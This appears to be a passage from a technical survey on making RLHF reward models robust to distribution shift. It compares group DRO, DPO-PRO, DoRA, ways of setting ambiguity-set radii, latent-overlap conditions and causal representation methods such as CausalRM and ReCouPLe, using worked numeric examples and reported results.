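Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the ball with named groups. The developer sorts the training examples into m groups, and the set contains every mixture of them. The average loss over a mixture can't exceed the loss of its worst group, so the objective reduces to

minimise over r: the largest of E₁[ loss(r) ], …, E_m[ loss(r) ],

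where each expectation averages over the comparisons in one group. Training requires a group label for every comparison, but the reward model doesn't need to know the group in deployment.

In the example, health is the worst group for both models, so the objective is 0.9 for the uneven model and 0.6 for the even one. Both figures assume a mixture made up entirely of health prompts, which is at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the labelling distribution. Group DRO allows this mixture because it specifies what can vary but doesn't limit how far.

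Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, set a limit without naming the groups. They minimise the average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the inputs. This is the same as capping the density ratio at 1/α, because a subpopulation with a share of one third can contain at most three times the usual proportion of any kind of prompt. If L(x) is the expected loss on prompt x, averaged over its responses and labels, the worst-case loss equals

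the minimum over η of η + (1/α) E[ max(0, L(x) − η) ].

Here η is a cut-off between the worst share α of prompts and the rest. For the uneven model with α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of all the health prompts and an equal number of writing prompts. The cut-off is 0.5 and the worst-case loss is 0.7.

The table compares the worst-case losses under different sets, assuming that all prompts in a category have the same expected loss.

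| Set | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling shares only | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Category shares within a total variation distance of 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Any subpopulation of at least a third of prompts | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Any subpopulation of at least a fifth of prompts | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Any mixture of the three categories | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Because L(x) averages over labels, the weights depend only on the prompt, which limits the influence of mislabelled comparisons. A developer can estimate L(x) directly if each prompt has several labels. When each prompt has only one, Duchi and colleagues assume that L(x) changes smoothly and borrow information from similar prompts. They prove a convergence rate that becomes very slow as the number of input dimensions grows, but they suspect the method works better in practice.

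They also let the developer restrict the shift to chosen variables, such as location, which brings subpopulation sets closer to meeting the demand that someone name what varies. Their basic method assumes that the labels for a given input don't change between subpopulations, which they consider reasonable when annotators produce the label from the input itself. This assumption fails for a reward model if the people who ask health questions want different answers from those the annotators preferred.

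Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on classifiers rather than reward models. Their language task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction, so the groups combined the correct answer with the presence or absence of such words. When training stopped early, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% for group DRO and 65.7% for ordinary training. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so weighting the groups differently changes little. A reward model that memorised its comparisons would have the same problem.

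Choosing the groups is harder for reward models. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour long answers. Sorting the comparisons by topic won't expose this if the longer answer usually wins in every topic, so the developer might add a group in which people preferred the shorter answer. But if people truly prefer the longer answer in 90% of comparisons and 5% of all labels are wrong, about a third of that group is mislabelled. Group DRO could then give that group most of the weight. Grouping by prompt alone avoids concentrating the errors but doesn't expose the model's reliance on length.

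A developer can also name what should stay fixed. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) looks for the worst subsample of a given size while holding the distribution of chosen variables constant. For example, the language of the prompts could vary within each topic while the topic shares stay the same. Even then, the worst case may be absurd, because naming a variable doesn't ensure that it shifts in a believable direction. In a medical example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the shifting variable is whether a doctor orders a laboratory test. In the worst subpopulation, sick patients become less likely to be tested and healthy ones more likely. For an assistant, the equivalent might be doctors asking for lay explanations while patients ask for dosage tables.

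### Limiting the set to preference labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, would leave prompts out of the set. They argue that developers control the pool of prompts and generate the responses themselves, so uncertainty about both falls as data accumulate. Iterative versions of DPO also update the prompts and responses during training. More data doesn't remove the noise in the labels, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, and AI judges make mistakes. Kim and colleagues add that a set covering prompts and responses as well as labels can give weight to very unlikely prompts, which may slow improvement on the data the model actually encounters.

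Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer response A to response B. It allows the true probability p to differ from q as long as

(p − q)² / ( q(1 − q) ) ≤ ε.

The worst case moves p by √(ε q(1 − q)) against the model's current preference. If four out of five annotators chose A, then q = 0.8, and ε = 0.05 lets the probability fall to 0.71. A model that fits this pair exactly would have a reward gap of 0.90 instead of 1.39. If the annotators split 55 to 45, the worst-case probability falls below one half and the best gap is zero. At this radius, the method learns no preference from any pair on which fewer than about 61% of annotators agree.

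Kim and colleagues show that the robust loss equals the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty equal to how far q can move times the reward gap. The method therefore adds little computation, but the penalty disappears when q is 0 or 1. A dataset with one click per pair has only those values, so DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO and gives no protection against a mistaken click. The developer can replace each 1 with a value such as 0.95, but this treats every label as equally doubtful.

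The argument for ignoring prompt shift depends on where the fresh prompts come from. If each round draws them from recent deployment traffic, the labelled distribution follows P_dep, though it still lags between a change in use and the next round of labels. More rounds drawn from the original pool only estimate P_lab more precisely and leave its distance from P_dep the same. Many developers don't collect labels in rounds. Xu and colleagues observe that alignment methods train on static preference datasets collected under controlled conditions.

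Prompt shift can also affect the method through q. Kim and colleagues suggest obtaining q from an AI judge or an existing reward model where human votes are scarce. Suppose the reward model has seen few health questions and gives a wrong answer a 99% chance of being preferred. With ε = 0.05, the set lets this probability fall only to about 97%. The protection is weakest where the judge is confidently wrong, which unfamiliar prompts are likely to cause. Their UltraFeedback experiment simulates flipped labels, so it tests robustness to label noise and not the claim that prompt shift needs no separate handling.

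### Scoring training samples against a target

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address a different change. Training data often mix responses that people prefer with responses from language models. They treat the preferred responses as the target distribution and give more weight to training samples that resemble it. Their method, DoRA, works as follows:

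1. Train classifiers to distinguish target responses from the others. In the experiments, this is a small BERT model that learns from the dataset's own preferred and rejected responses.
2. Convert the classifier's probability that a response comes from the target into odds. After a correction for sample sizes, the odds estimate a density ratio.
3. Combine the ratios for all responses to a prompt into one score h, with a cap that stops any response from dominating.
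4. Minimise λ log( average of exp( h × loss / λ ) ), where λ controls how strongly training concentrates on high values.

Without h, this is the usual objective for a KL ball, which gives the most weight to the samples with the highest losses, whether or not they are useful. Under that objective, two samples with a loss of 2 count equally. If their scores are 0.2 and 1.5 and λ = 1, DoRA gives the second about 100 times the influence of the first on the update. A strange or mislabelled sample with a high loss therefore has little effect if the classifier gives it a low score.

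DoRA handles response shift, since its classifiers separate types of response rather than separating labelling prompts from deployment prompts. Zhu and colleagues motivate the method partly by the biases of reward models that label synthetic data. But DoRA's target comes from the training labels, so a classifier trained on biased choices will learn the bias as part of the target. For example, if the labels favour long answers, long answers will receive high scores.

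The evidence on pairwise data is modest. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, adding DoRA to DPO changed the win rate of a Mistral-7B model from 74.8% to 75.4%, well within the reported margins of error. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 72.9% to 75.4%. Zhu and colleagues' claim that DoRA had the lowest loss rate of all the methods compared is true for Llama but not for Mistral, where DoRA lost 21.4% of the time and a method designed for flipped labels lost 20.0%.

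### A radius from statistical confidence

The developer also has to decide how large to make the set. The traditional rule in statistics is to choose the radius so that the ball contains the distribution that produced the data with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2020) describes the version for distances such as KL. If the true distribution belongs to the same parametric family as the one estimated from n samples, 2n times the KL divergence between them approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the family has free parameters.

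Three category shares have two free parameters, because they must add up to 1. With 10,000 labelled prompts, the 95% radius is 5.99 / 20,000, or 0.0003 nats. The KL divergence between labelling and deployment in the example is 0.167, more than 500 times as large. Ma and colleagues also derive an approximation that relates the radius to performance. When it is applied to a loss, the worst case exceeds the average by about √(2ε × variance of the loss), where ε is the radius. For the uneven model, a radius of 0.0003 adds 0.0045 to the average loss of 0.42, while the change in deployment adds 0.12.

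The rule covers the error from seeing a limited sample of P_lab, as statisticians designed it to. It contains no information about how P_dep will differ. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the radius towards zero, even though P_dep does not change.

A Wasserstein ball can have the opposite problem. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a bound under which the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n samples of data with many dimensions d. Halving the radius then takes 2^d times as many samples. For ten dimensions that is a factor of 1,024, and for a 768-dimensional embedding the factor has 232 digits. The paper obtains faster rates by assuming that the data consist of independent parts, but the topic, length and tone of a prompt are rarely independent. The resulting ball may be large enough to contain a future shift, but its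 size comes from poor knowledge of the past distribution and does not measure how far the distribution will shift.

### A radius from the chance that each feature changes

Expert judgement can enter the set more directly. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, study predictions such as the risk of homelessness, where the wording of a survey question may change and alter people's recorded answers. For each feature, the analyst estimates from past data or expert opinion the probability u that it stays the same. If a categorical feature has K possible values, changing it costs

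log( u(K − 1) / (1 − u) )

in the Wasserstein distance. Stable features are expensive to change, so the set allows fewer changes to them. The radius is −log θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller value means more robustness.

Suppose a developer estimates that a prompt's topic, which has three possible values, has an 80% chance of staying the same, and that its language, which has ten, has a 95% chance. Changing the topic then has a cost of 2.08, and changing the language has a cost of 5.14. At θ = 0.5 the radius is 0.69, which allows a third of the prompts to change topic, or 13% to change language, or a combination with the same total cost. At θ = 0.1 the radius is 2.30, and every prompt can change topic. The developer has replaced an abstract distance with estimates that colleagues can dispute, but must still choose θ, which has a large effect.

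The probabilities also mean something different for prompts. When a housing survey is reworded, they describe whether the same applicant's recorded answer will change. A prompt doesn't change from a question about Python into one about medication. The mix of prompts changes because different people arrive or the same people ask for other things, so u becomes the share of probability that stays in its category. In the absence of other information, Sun and colleagues treat changes to every other value as equally likely, but changes in use often favor particular categories.

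In tests on public datasets, their robust model improved on the existing method, reducing average calibration error by up to 36%. They report that it still did well when the probability estimates were imprecise. The tests used logistic regression on tabular data, so they don't establish that the rule works for reward models.

### A radius from coverage of past shifts

Another option is to work out how large the radius would have needed to be to cover past shifts. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applies distributional robustness to prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability. The standard method finds an error threshold that, for example, 90% of validation examples stay below, and assumes that future data will resemble the validation data. On nine regression datasets, Cauchois and colleagues found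 that the coverage of prediction sets built for 95% often fell below that level after even small shifts in the test inputs.

Their remedy is to raise the threshold until coverage holds for every distribution within the radius. In the example, the chi-squared distance is 0.467, so a threshold must cover 98.4% of validation cases to guarantee covering 90% of deployment cases. A developer could use such a threshold as an upper bound on a reward model's prediction loss for 90% of deployment comparisons.

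The guarantee requires the true shift to be no larger than the assumed one. Cauchois and colleagues also propose a way to estimate plausible shifts from data, which they describe as heuristic. They cite evidence against setting the radius to zero, since even a careful repeat of a data collection can produce a noticeable shift. When other researchers rebuilt two image test sets by following the original procedures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet.

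*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) reshapes the set as well as choosing its radius. The method checks where each past outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, one outcome in ten falls in the lowest tenth of its forecast, one in ten in the next, and so on. Departures from this pattern show where the forecast puts too much or too little probability, and the method uses them to move the ball's centre and change its distance measure.

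They tested it on power outages in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024. Each month's decision used only earlier data, and they set the radius from the preceding 12 months, targeting 90% empirical coverage. The method generally led to better decisions than robust optimisation around a fixed or periodically retrained forecast. Their theorem about the radius assumes that the calibration data are independent draws from one distribution and that each outcome is a single number. A drifting series violates the first assumption. The second holds for a reward model's loss on a prompt but not for the prompt itself.

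A developer could apply the same idea to monthly samples of prompts by choosing a radius that would have covered 11 of the last 12 months. If the months were interchangeable, the next one would still have a 2 in 13 chance, or about 15%, of exceeding that radius. The chance is higher if use drifts steadily in one direction and the developer measures distance from a fixed labelling date, because each month's distance will then be the largest so far.

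### A radius from dated records of use

Records of actual use are the most direct evidence of how much prompts change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a random sample of messages from consumer accounts and estimated the daily number of work-related messages.

| Messages | June 2024 (millions a day) | Share | June 2025 (millions a day) | Share | Density ratio |
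|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 | 53% | 1,911 | 73% | 1.38 |
| Related to work | 213 | 47% | 716 | 27% | 0.58 |

The total variation distance between the two dates is ½ (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. If a developer had labelled prompts in June 2024 and used the reward model a year later, a ball of radius 0.20 would have been just large enough to contain the change in these two categories. Work messages more than tripled over the year even though their share fell, so a developer who tracked only the number of work messages would have missed the fall in share.

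The total variation distance is the same as in the three-category example, but the error bound grows less here. The chi-squared distance is 0.16, compared with 0.467 in the example, so the prompt factor is 1.08 rather than 1.21. The example's factor is larger because the increase came in a category that was rare at labelling, while both kinds of message here were common in June 2024. The developer therefore can't work out from a total variation radius alone how much the reward model's error can grow.

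The total variation distance also depends on the choice of categories. Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it, because opposite movements within a single category cancel out. Suppose non-work messages consisted of creative writing, which fell from 15% to 10% of all messages, and everything else, which rose from 38% to 63%. Non-work messages as a whole would still rise from 53% to 73%, but splitting them into these two categories would raise the distance from 0.20 to 0.25.

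When categories are fine, sampling error can also look like drift. If prompts fell into 1,000 equally common categories whose true shares never changed, two random samples of 10,000 prompts would still differ by a total variation distance of about 0.18, almost as much as a year of real change in the share of work messages. A developer can estimate the distance due to sampling error by splitting the prompts from one date into random halves and comparing them. The categories should be those on which the reward model's accuracy differs, and each needs enough prompts to measure its share.

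Classification errors can instead make the measured distance too small. If an automated classifier labels 10% of work messages as non-work and 10% of non-work messages as work, the measured difference between the dates is a fifth smaller than the true one, so a true distance of 0.25 is measured as 0.20. The sample also excludes people who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and business and education accounts. A reward model that also serves those users has a different P_dep.

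Tracking who uses the product is a poor substitute for tracking prompts. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% to 52% between January 2024 and July 2025. That is a distance of 0.15 between user populations, but it doesn't show what those users asked. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of work messages fell mainly because existing cohorts changed their use, rather than because new cohorts arrived, so a shift set that varied only the mix of old and new users would have missed most of that fall.

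Using 0.20 as the radius for the following year assumes that use will keep changing at a similar pace. Data from two dates can't show whether the share changed gradually or moved further and then partly reversed. About 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and if such requests fall during school holidays, comparing one June with the next won't show the drop. Monthly records would show both the usual change and the largest one. The published figures end in mid-2025, so a developer setting a radius in late 2026 needs newer data, preferably from the product in question.

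Starting from the June 2025 shares, a single radius of 0.20 also allows work messages to fall to 7% or return to 47%. A developer could use more of the record with the sets that Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) describe in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They divide the data into regions and limit how much probability can leave each one and how far it can move. If different categories lie at distance 1, a developer could let up to 0.20 leave the work category and only 0.02 leave the non-work category. Papagoudis and Boskos choose the limits by checking how often the set contains distributions from a class that the analyst selects, and they don't prove a guarantee for finite samples. For an assistant, the class could consist of changes from earlier periods.

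### Why past drift need not bound a product launch

Past drift was recorded while a product kept roughly the same purpose and audience, but a launch can change both in one day. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and they cite a figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The difference suggests how much the prompts of two general assistants can vary when their users differ, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers all messages and the second covers only conversations about work.

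Suppose 4.2% of the messages to a company's assistant concern programming. The company then releases a coding tool that shares the assistant's reward model, and 90% of the tool's prompts concern programming. The distance between the two products' prompt distributions is at least 0.86. If the tool soon accounts for a quarter of all messages, the combined distribution moves by at least a quarter of that distance, or 0.21. The launch then produces as much change as the year between June 2024 and June 2025. Even many years of past records don't protect against this unless they include a similar launch.

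Raising the radius to allow for launches would bring back the implausible shifts that this approach is meant to exclude. The company knows what it is about to release, so it can add the coding tool's prompts as a named group and limit their share. The set would then consist of the mixtures

(1 − λ) × current prompts + λ × launch prompts, with λ between 0 and, say, 0.4.

The expected loss is linear in λ, so the worst case lies at one end of the range. The developer has to evaluate only the current distribution and the mixture with 40% launch prompts. Test users can supply sample prompts before the release, and the sales forecast gives a first estimate of λ. To calculate the loss on the launch group, the developer still needs human-labelled comparisons for those prompts, or a reason to believe that the existing comparisons apply to them.

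## The case that latent overlap decides what can be learned

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conditions under which existing comparisons reveal people's preferences on new prompts, such as those sent to a newly launched coding tool. The most demanding condition is that the comparisons contain every combination of the features that determine people's preferences. If their account is right, a developer should check this before choosing a shift set, because reweighting the data cannot show how people would judge a missing combination.

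### Comparisons as treatments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow a framework that statisticians use for drug trials. Each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, and the trial reveals only one of them. In preference learning, the treatment is the prompt and the two responses an annotator sees, and the outcome is the annotator's choice. Let L(x; y, y′) be the choice an annotator would make between responses y and y′ to prompt x, with 1 for y and 0 for y′. The annotator has a potential choice for every possible comparison, but the data contain only the few choices the annotator made, and a reward model has to predict the rest.

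Three assumptions make this possible. Here X, Y and Y′ are the prompt and responses the annotator saw, and L is the recorded label.

- Consistency: the recorded label is the annotator's potential choice for that comparison, so L = L(X; Y, Y′). An interface that sometimes swapped the two answers would violate this.
- Unconfoundedness: annotators' potential choices don't depend on which comparisons they receive, so L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′) for every x, y and y′. Assigning comparisons at random ensures this.
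- Positivity: every comparison has some chance of appearing, so 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

Together they give

E[ L(x; y, y′) ] = E[ L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ ].

The left side is the share of all annotators who would choose y, and the right side is the share who chose it among those who saw the comparison. Unconfoundedness makes the annotators who saw the comparison representative, positivity ensures that some annotators saw it, and consistency means that their labels record their choices. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the share into a difference in reward.

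Positivity is unattainable for raw text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word prompts, and even if only a tiny fraction make sense, no dataset could contain them all.

### From texts to features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity over texts with two assumptions about features. The first, latent sufficiency, holds if a text affects the reward only through a limited set of features. Some features, z_x, belong to the prompt x, such as its topic or the type of task. Others, z_y, describe the response y in relation to the prompt, such as its truthfulness or length. The reward r(x, y) then equals r(z_x, z_y).

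Latent positivity, or latent overlap, holds if every combination of these features has some chance of appearing in a comparison:

0 < P( Z_x = z_x, Z_y = z_y, Z_y′ = z_y′ ) < 1.

With consistency and unconfoundedness, the two assumptions give

E[ L(x; y, y′) ] = E[ L | Z_x = z_x, Z_y = z_y, Z_y′ = z_y′ ].

A developer could then predict the preference between two unseen answers in three steps:

1. Work out the features of the prompt and of both answers.
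2. Find the collected comparisons with the same features.
3. Calculate how often annotators chose the corresponding answer.

A question about a newly approved medicine would pose no problem if the data included other health questions in which a long, truthful answer was compared with a short, false one.

The prompt's features would cancel if they only added a constant to the reward, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this is rare. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the value of conciseness depends on the task. For the same reason, health comparisons can replace missing legal ones only if people judge both kinds of answer by the same standards.

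The condition applies to the prompt and both responses jointly, so it is stricter than it may look. Suppose half the coding prompts in a dataset come with two long answers and the other half with two short ones. Coding prompts, long answers and short answers are all common, but no comparison shows which length people prefer for code. Three topics and four types of answer (truthful or false, long or short) give 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations to cover.

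The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Leaving out a feature that affects the reward violates sufficiency, and the model may attribute that feature's effect to another that usually accompanies it. But adding features makes overlap harder to achieve, since ten yes-or-no features of a response already give more than a million ordered pairs of answer types for each topic.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback

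Features that matter are often correlated. Complete answers are rarely succinct, and answers to professional questions are rarely informal. To measure how this affects a reward model, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, in which each response is scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined an artificial reward of ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following and labelled the response with the higher reward in each pair as preferred, choosing at random when the rewards were equal. The reward model was trained only on the texts and labels. It was a small network that took fixed embeddings from Llama-3-8B as input.

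They made four training sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in the correlation c between how much more truthful one response was than the other and how much better it followed the instructions. They then tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation, and on a shifted set with a correlation of −0.8, in which the more truthful response always followed the instructions less well. The third column below is calculated from c. It gives the share of training pairs in which the two features would disagree if the differences followed a normal distribution, which is ½ − arcsin(c)/π.

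| Correlation c in training | Accuracy, same distribution (%) | Pairs in which the features disagree (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 50 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 40 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 30 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 14 | 57.8 |

Only the disagreeing pairs show how much each feature is worth. If response A is better than B on both features, any positive weights put A first. Suppose instead that A scores 2 points higher for truthfulness and 1 point lower for instruction-following. Under the true weights of 0.25 and 0.75, A's score minus B's is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so B should win. Under a reward model that weights the features equally, at 0.5 each, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so A wins.

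Across all of UltraFeedback the correlation is 0.63, so the third row is closest to what a developer would get without any selection. In that row, accuracy is 67.8% on the same distribution but 59.7% on the shifted set, a drop that a same-distribution test would not reveal. Part of the drop is unrelated to overlap, because the shifted set contains only the harder, disagreeing pairs. Even when c is 0, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on the shifted set than on the same distribution. The 6.7-point fall in accuracy down the last column is a better measure of the effect of the correlation itself.

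Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem caused by near-violations of positivity, not a failure of identification. If the two features always differed by the same amount, weights of ¼ and ¾ would produce the same labels as weights of ¾ and ¼, and no amount of data could tell them apart. At c = 0.9, some pairs still disagree, so unlimited data would determine the weights.

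This explanation is probably incomplete. Even at c = 0.9, the normal approximation implies more than 2,000 disagreeing pairs, which is plenty for estimating two weights if the network is given both scores. But the network has to infer the scores from embeddings, and an accuracy below 70% on labels that mostly follow a fixed rule suggests it infers them poorly. Suppose the embedding encodes truthfulness exactly, but instruction-following with an error as large as its natural variation. The best predictor at c = 0 gives truthfulness a weight of 0.25 and the noisy reading of instruction-following 0.38. At c = 0.9 the weights become 0.82 and 0.12, because truthfulness then predicts instruction-following better than the noisy reading does. More comparisons of the same kind would not change those weights. Overlap in the true features therefore gives limited protection when the model's own features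 are incomplete.

### Labellers who choose their own prompts

Many developers collect comparisons from users who write a prompt and then judge the answers. This can violate unconfoundedness, because the same characteristics may affect both what people ask and which answers they prefer. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers.

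Suppose experts write 80% of the labelled health prompts and prefer the technical answer 90% of the time, while lay users prefer it 20% of the time. Together they prefer the technical answer in 76% of the health comparisons. If experts write only 10% of the health prompts in deployment, users prefer the technical answer 27% of the time. Giving health prompts more weight in training makes this mismatch worse, since the reward model learns the experts' preference more strongly.

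A developer who records each annotator's expertise can correct for it. The assumptions then have to hold within each group, so lay annotators must also see every combination of features. Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes the confounding, although an average over both groups still hides their disagreement.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a severe case of this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preference comparisons. Annotators had judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to provocative prompts for harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already added synthetic labels for the other objective to each part of the dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the annotator's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training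 set had 30,000 comparisons, divided equally between the objectives.

They compared three reward models, all built on fixed Llama-3-8B embeddings:

- The base model receives the objective as an extra input.
- The multihead model turns the embedding into a shared representation, then scores it with a separate output network for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training changes the representation so that the guess fails, in order to remove information about the type of prompt.

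The table shows accuracy on mismatched comparisons, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness.

| Objective matches prompt type in training | Base (%) | Multihead (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

When prompt type and objective are completely tied, all three models stay below 55% accuracy, and the adversarial model, otherwise the best, comes last. It scores 68.4% on matching comparisons, so a developer who tested it only on data collected in the usual way would not notice the failure. The 3,000 mismatched comparisons in the 90% training set raise the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than half of the gain from making prompt type and objective unrelated. The base model gains only 1 point from them. The better architecture therefore helped only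 when the training data contained some overlap, even if it was scarce.

The adversarial method is hard to reconcile with the argument that prompt features rarely cancel. If the danger of a request changes what counts as a helpful answer, a representation without the prompt type lacks information the reward depends on. Accuracy still improved in this experiment, but the labels on the mismatched comparisons were synthetic, and human labels could give a different result.

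Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the architecture have inherent limits and that developers should collect comparisons differently. They recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, balancing these pairs across groups of annotators, and focusing on cases where the model is uncertain. They also recommend asking annotators to explain their choices. For truthfulness and instruction-following, a developer could pair an accurate answer that ignores the requested format with an inaccurate one that follows it. The proposal requires changing one feature of a text without altering the others, which is often difficult. For instance, shortening a medical answer may remove a warning.

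### Learning without every combination

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concede that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may allow learning under weaker conditions. The Bradley–Terry model is a reason to expect this. With three topics and four types of answer, there are six possible pairings of different types per topic, or 18 in all, ignoring order. But three suitable pairings per topic, or nine in all, are enough to link the four types through a chain of comparisons. If the topic doesn't affect the value of an answer, three pairings are enough in total. If the values of truthfulness and length also add up, two are enough.

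Each of these ways to use fewer comparisons relies on an assumption that only the missing comparisons could refute. Suppose no answer in the data is both truthful and short, and the comparisons show that truthfulness is worth 2 and brevity is worth 1. Adding these values gives a truthful, short answer a reward of 3. Patients who find such answers incomplete may value them at only 1.5, but the data would not show this.

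In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two results that don't require full overlap. One applies if the developer can record a stand-in for a suspected bias, such as response length. The data then determine the features that are independent of the stand-in, up to an invertible transformation, provided that changing the stand-in changes the distribution of the biased features richly enough. Two values of the stand-in can be enough. The independence requirement is a weakness because, if truthful answers tend to be longer, truthfulness is statistically dependent on length and the theory treats it as a feature to discard. A correlation that reduces overlap can therefore make the reward model lose a feature that people care about.

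The other result needs no stand-in, but uses several annotators whose rewards are linear in the features. Every annotator must care about all the genuine features, and no spurious feature may influence every annotator. Ng and colleagues point out that a spurious factor shared by every annotator, such as a general liking for long answers, can't be told from a real cause. The features must also vary in enough independent directions, which rules out two features that always vary together.

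### Factored representations

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate genuine from spurious features without naming either. Their method, CausalRM, splits the language model's embedding into two vectors and calculates the reward from only one of them. Training combines four objectives:

- The reward vector should predict the labels, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
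- Both vectors should hold as little information as possible.
- The two vectors together should be able to reproduce the original embedding.
- A second network should be unable to predict the labels from the other vector.

With seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, CausalRM raised average accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics datasets from 83.0% to 85.6%, and on unfamiliar dialogue datasets from 59.7% to 62.3%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the solution's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model.

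They tested resistance to a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the dialogue training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. The standard model's accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower.

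This is strong evidence of robustness to that phrase, but not to missing overlap. If Yang and colleagues chose independently which responses to add the phrase to, it appeared only on the preferred response in 64% of comparisons, only on the rejected one in 4%, and on both or neither in 32%, so every combination occurred. The difficulty was instead that they added the phrase after people had made their choices, which violates unconfoundedness. When only one response has the phrase, that response is the preferred one by odds of 16 to 1, so ordinary training would reward the phrase even with unlimited data.

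CausalRM's objectives don't explain why it resisted the phrase. The phrase predicts the labels, so the Bradley–Terry loss favours including it in the reward vector and the adversarial objective removes it from the other vector. The information penalty may have discouraged the model from storing the phrase, but that penalty applies equally to genuine features.

Yang and colleagues prove that the genuine features can be recovered, but the theorem assumes several environments in which the spurious features vary while people's judgements stay the same. It also assumes that the reward vector has the same distribution in all of them. Their training procedure receives no environment labels and doesn't enforce this shared distribution. If longer answers are more truthful throughout the training data, nothing guarantees that truthfulness will end up in the reward vector and length in the other vector.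 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the two kinds of feature can be separated.

### Reasons attached to preferences

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add annotators' reasons to the preference comparisons. Their experiments use simulated robots, and people's preferences are between trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If an annotator prefers picking up a large red cube to picking up a small blue one, the label alone doesn't show whether size or colour mattered. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" shows that size did.

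ReCouPLe uses a fixed language model to turn the reason into a vector. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part parallel to that vector and a part perpendicular to it. The reward model has to predict the preference from the parallel part. In the stricter version, a penalty keeps the perpendicular part's contribution equal for both trajectories.

In the training data, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. A standard reward model trained on both tasks chose the correct trajectory in 60% of picking comparisons and 82% of placing comparisons, while the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82% and 94%. When a quarter of the training comparisons included reasons, it reached 78% and 94%. In an experiment with four tasks, however, the strict version did worse than the standard model on pulling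 a cube with swapped colours, scoring 86% compared with 91%.

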